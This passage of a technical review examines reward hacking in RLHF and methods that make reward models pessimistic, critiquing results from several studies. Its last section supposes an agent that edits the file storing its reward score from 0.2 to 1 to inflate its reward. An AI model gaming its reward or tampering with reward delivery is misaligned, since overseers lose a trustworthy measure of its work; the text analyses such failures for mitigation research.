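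Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and more varied ensembles. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. On familiar data, these were almost equally accurate. The largest ones for summarization averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when scoring the same 16 outputs, reward models from different pretraining runs often gave the highest score to different outputs, and on two of the tasks they did so more than half the time. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than ensembles whose members shared their pretraining, and both did better than single reward models.

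Even the best ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Summaries became too short when the researchers tuned for factual accuracy and too long when they tuned for quality, and chat assistants overused formulaic answers. All the ensemble members rewarded these faults, so no rule for combining their scores could remove them. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the lowest score generally did worse than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. The two studies used different judges, models and tasks, so it is unclear why the lowest score worked well in one and poorly in the other.

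### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a single reward model to be pessimistic. They start with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly let it choose the best of 64 outputs. They then adjust it to lower the scores of its chosen outputs, relative to those of a reference model, while it still predicts the recorded preferences. In symbols, they look for the reward model $r$ that minimizes

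$$V_r(\pi_r)-V_r(\pi_0)+c\,L(r),$$

where $V_r(\pi)$ is a policy's average score under $r$, $\pi_r$ is best-of-n sampling with $r$, $\pi_0$ is the reference model, $L(r)$ measures how badly $r$ predicts the preferences, and $c$ is a weight. If the data do not support a high score, training can lower it at little cost. RAMBO treats its world model in much the same way.

Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting choices are nearly as good as those of any best-of-n policy the dataset covers, if the true reward is among the reward models considered. Their bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons, but it also contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, where rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$. This factor is about 22,000 for $R=5$, so even with 100,000 comparisons the bound would exceed the largest possible gap.

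The main experiment used language models and reward models with about a billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. A larger language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, compared each summary with one written by a person. The table shows how often it preferred the tuned model's summary after reinforcement learning, with the KL divergence from the reference model in brackets:

| Reward model | With the KL penalty | Without it |
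|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model, pessimism raised the win rate from 7.2% to 40.8%, which is good evidence that it removed most of the overestimates the language model would otherwise have exploited. Adding the penalty made the result worse. Xu and colleagues conclude that the penalty rules out good policies merely because they are far from the reference model. The agent in the Mixtral experiment fell silent when allowed only 20 nats of divergence, so the size of the divergence alone does not reliably show whether a model has gone wrong.

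The improvement over standard tuning is much smaller. Averaged over two runs, the win rates were 41.4% for the pessimistic method and 40.5% for the ordinary reward model with a penalty. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred the pessimistic method's summaries to those from standard tuning 57% of the time. It preferred them to summaries from direct preference optimization (DPO), which tunes a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, only about 51% of the time.

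The researchers also had models continue film reviews in a positive tone. The pessimistic method scored 98.3 in the first run, compared with 95.0 for DPO. Its average over two runs was 96.1, so it scored about 93.9 in the second, below DPO's score. The summarization result also depends on an AI judge, which may make errors that a heavily tuned model can exploit.

With best-of-$n$ sampling for $n$ from 16 to 128, the pessimistic reward model won between 36.6% and 39.2% of comparisons, and the ordinary one won between 28.4% and 34.2%. Pessimism therefore improved the choices in this test, but the test doesn't show that it prevented a decline, because the ordinary reward model's win rate never fell as $n$ grew.

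### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply pessimism only when choosing among outputs, and leave the language model and the reward model unchanged. They train a small network on typical outputs from the language model to predict the activity in one layer of the reward model. Its predictions tend to be worse for unusual outputs, so they subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward model's score. Earlier researchers used the same kind of error as a bonus to encourage agents to explore unfamiliar places.

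In the tests, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers to each question. The researchers trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with 512:

| Questions | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
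|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline, and combining it with the reward model gave the best accuracy. On the two harder sets, pessimism reduced the accuracy lost by using the reward model's scores, but ignoring the scores and choosing the most typical answer worked best.

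Part of the benefit may come from removing badly formatted answers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty works partly this way on easier problems. They describe a long, wrong answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000, although it lacked the final line that the instructions required. The penalty moved it down to 996th, while a short, correct answer in the required format rose from 976th to first. Comparing the penalty with a simple format filter would show how much of the benefit comes from something else.

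The quality of the warning also depended on what the predictor learned. Training it to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's layer lowered the best accuracy with 512 answers from 81.0% to 74.9%. Larger predictors matched the layer more closely but led to slightly worse choices, because they also predicted well for unusual outputs and so were worse at detecting them.

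Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats ordinary best-of-n sampling in a simplified linear setting, where the reward model is accurate on familiar features and wrong only on unfamiliar ones. Like the penalties in offline reinforcement learning, their penalty can't detect an error that recurs in familiar data.

### Discounting rewards that raters disagree about

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes a method for learning from human feedback, but tests it on grid worlds and simulated robots rather than language models. The agent keeps five estimates of each action's value and also receives reward ratings from three simulated people. With the settings in the main experiments, it scores each action by

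$$J=\frac{\bar Q}{1+s_Q+s_h},$$

where $\bar Q$ is the average estimated value, $s_Q$ is the standard deviation of the five estimates and $s_h$ is the standard deviation of the three ratings.

In the grid worlds, reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and each step subtracts 0.1. Trap squares give 4, although entering them is bad by the true objective. On a ten-by-ten grid with three traps, DQN, an ordinary learner, entered traps 4,289.5 times on average over the last 100 episodes. The discounting agent entered them 274 times, or 93.6% less often. Three more conservative methods did no better than DQN, with between 4,301 and 4,367 visits. In Singha's separate comparison of grid sizes, the counts for the same grid and period are 141 for DQN and 10 for the discounting agent. These are inconsistent with the first counts, though the proportional reduction is similar.

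On a smaller grid, Singha tested the parts of the method separately. The ordinary learner entered the trap about 16 times. Measuring both kinds of disagreement without discounting the reward reduced the count only to 13.5. Discounting for disagreement among the value estimates reduced it to 4, discounting for disagreement among the raters reduced it to 9, and using both discounts brought it close to zero. Measuring uncertainty therefore helped little unless it changed the agent's choices.

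These results are weak evidence that the method can find flawed rewards by itself. Singha made one simulated rater much noisier at the traps than elsewhere, so the disagreement marked the squares the agent was supposed to avoid. Real raters might all approve of a trap, just as all the members of an ensemble can share an error.

The agent may also have failed at its task. On the smaller grid, its average true return was −4.0, the same as it would get by walking for all 40 steps without reaching the goal or the trap. Its observed return was 9.1. Singha gives the gap between the two as 3.2, but by the study's definition it should be at least 13.1.

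Another flaw in the formula is that it is pessimistic only about positive values. Suppose one action has a certain value of −1, and another has an estimated value of −2 with a combined disagreement of 3. The first scores −1 and the second scores −2/4, or −0.5, so the agent prefers the second. Uncertainty raises negative scores, which favors uncertain actions when every option looks bad. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers an action's score applies only when the estimated value is positive.

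### When conservatism seemed to backfire

In contrast to these favourable results, Sahoo and colleagues found that the measured damage from reward hacking rose from 31.1 to 145.8 as offline training became more conservative. They tuned Qwen3-14B offline with DPO, then trained it online on GSM8K problems and tracked how many answers were correct. To measure damage, they rescaled the ensemble's score and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the rescaled accuracy from the rescaled score, and added up the positive differences over the run.

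With only three settings, the damage figures can fall in six possible orders, so they would increase from each setting to the next by chance one time in six. But Sahoo and colleagues report the trend as statistically significant. They recommend that future benchmarks use at least three random seeds per setting, but give no error bars for their own damage figures. They also recommend a limit on conservatism based on a curve with three adjustable parameters fitted to the three points, though they concede that such a curve would fit exactly regardless.

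The damage measure is also fragile. The difference was negative for most of the run and fell as low as −3 million for the least conservative version. A likely cause is that the starting accuracy was zero. The measure divides by starting accuracy and replaces zero with about 0.0000001, so a later accuracy of 36% would produce a difference of about −3 million. The measure counts only positive differences, so it would leave out such an improvement.

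The three versions had nearly equal entropy, a measure of how varied their word choices were, which counts against the explanation that conservatism narrows the range of outputs. The derivation in the appendix implies that entropy should rise with conservatism, contrary to the proposition it is meant to prove. The outputs of the most conservative version were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data than those of the least conservative one, although Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservatism pushes outputs away from that data.

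Staying close to a reference model is also different from assuming the lowest plausible reward. During the online stage, the learner maximized the average of the three reward models' scores, not the minimum. The same conservatism setting also controlled the strength of the online penalty, so the three versions differed in both their earlier and later training. Disagreement among the reward models rose with conservatism, from 1.80 to 2.09. A pessimistic score would have penalized this disagreement, so the experiment gives little reason to expect a pessimistic ensemble to backfire.

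### Exploiting a score and testing its delivery

In the text experiments, the language model writes an output and the reward model then scores it. The language model may find wording that the reward model overrates, but it can't change the score after the reward model has computed it. Singha's traps are similar, because the agent can enter a square with a misleading reward but can't interfere with how the program delivers that reward. These experiments therefore test whether pessimism limits the exploitation of a flawed score, but not whether it stops an agent from experimenting on the reward channel.

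Suppose instead that an agent built on a language model works on the computer that stores its scores. Five reward models score its work, and a program writes the lowest score, 0.2, to a file. If the agent changes the number in the file to 1, its reward is 1. The ensemble's pessimism has no effect because the designers applied it before the score reached the file, where the agent interferes. Cohen and Hutter's agent applies pessimism in its own planning, where it can compare a world model in which reward depends on the number in the file with one in which reward depends on the quality of the work.

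An ensemble could still discourage failed tampering. If the record of the agent's work showed an attempt to edit the file, one reward model that scored the attempt badly would be enough to lower the reward, and training would make further attempts less likely. This is ordinary supervision, and it requires at least one model to recognize the attempt. If the edit succeeded, the agent would receive a reward of 1 and training would reinforce the tampering.

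The usual way of tuning on text also gives a model little reason to run a tampering experiment, whether or not its reward is pessimistic. The model receives one score for a finished output and then starts over with a new prompt, so, like an offline policy without memory, it could not use what it learned. If neither an ordinary reward model nor a pessimistic one led to such an experiment, comparing the two would not show whether pessimism prevents it.
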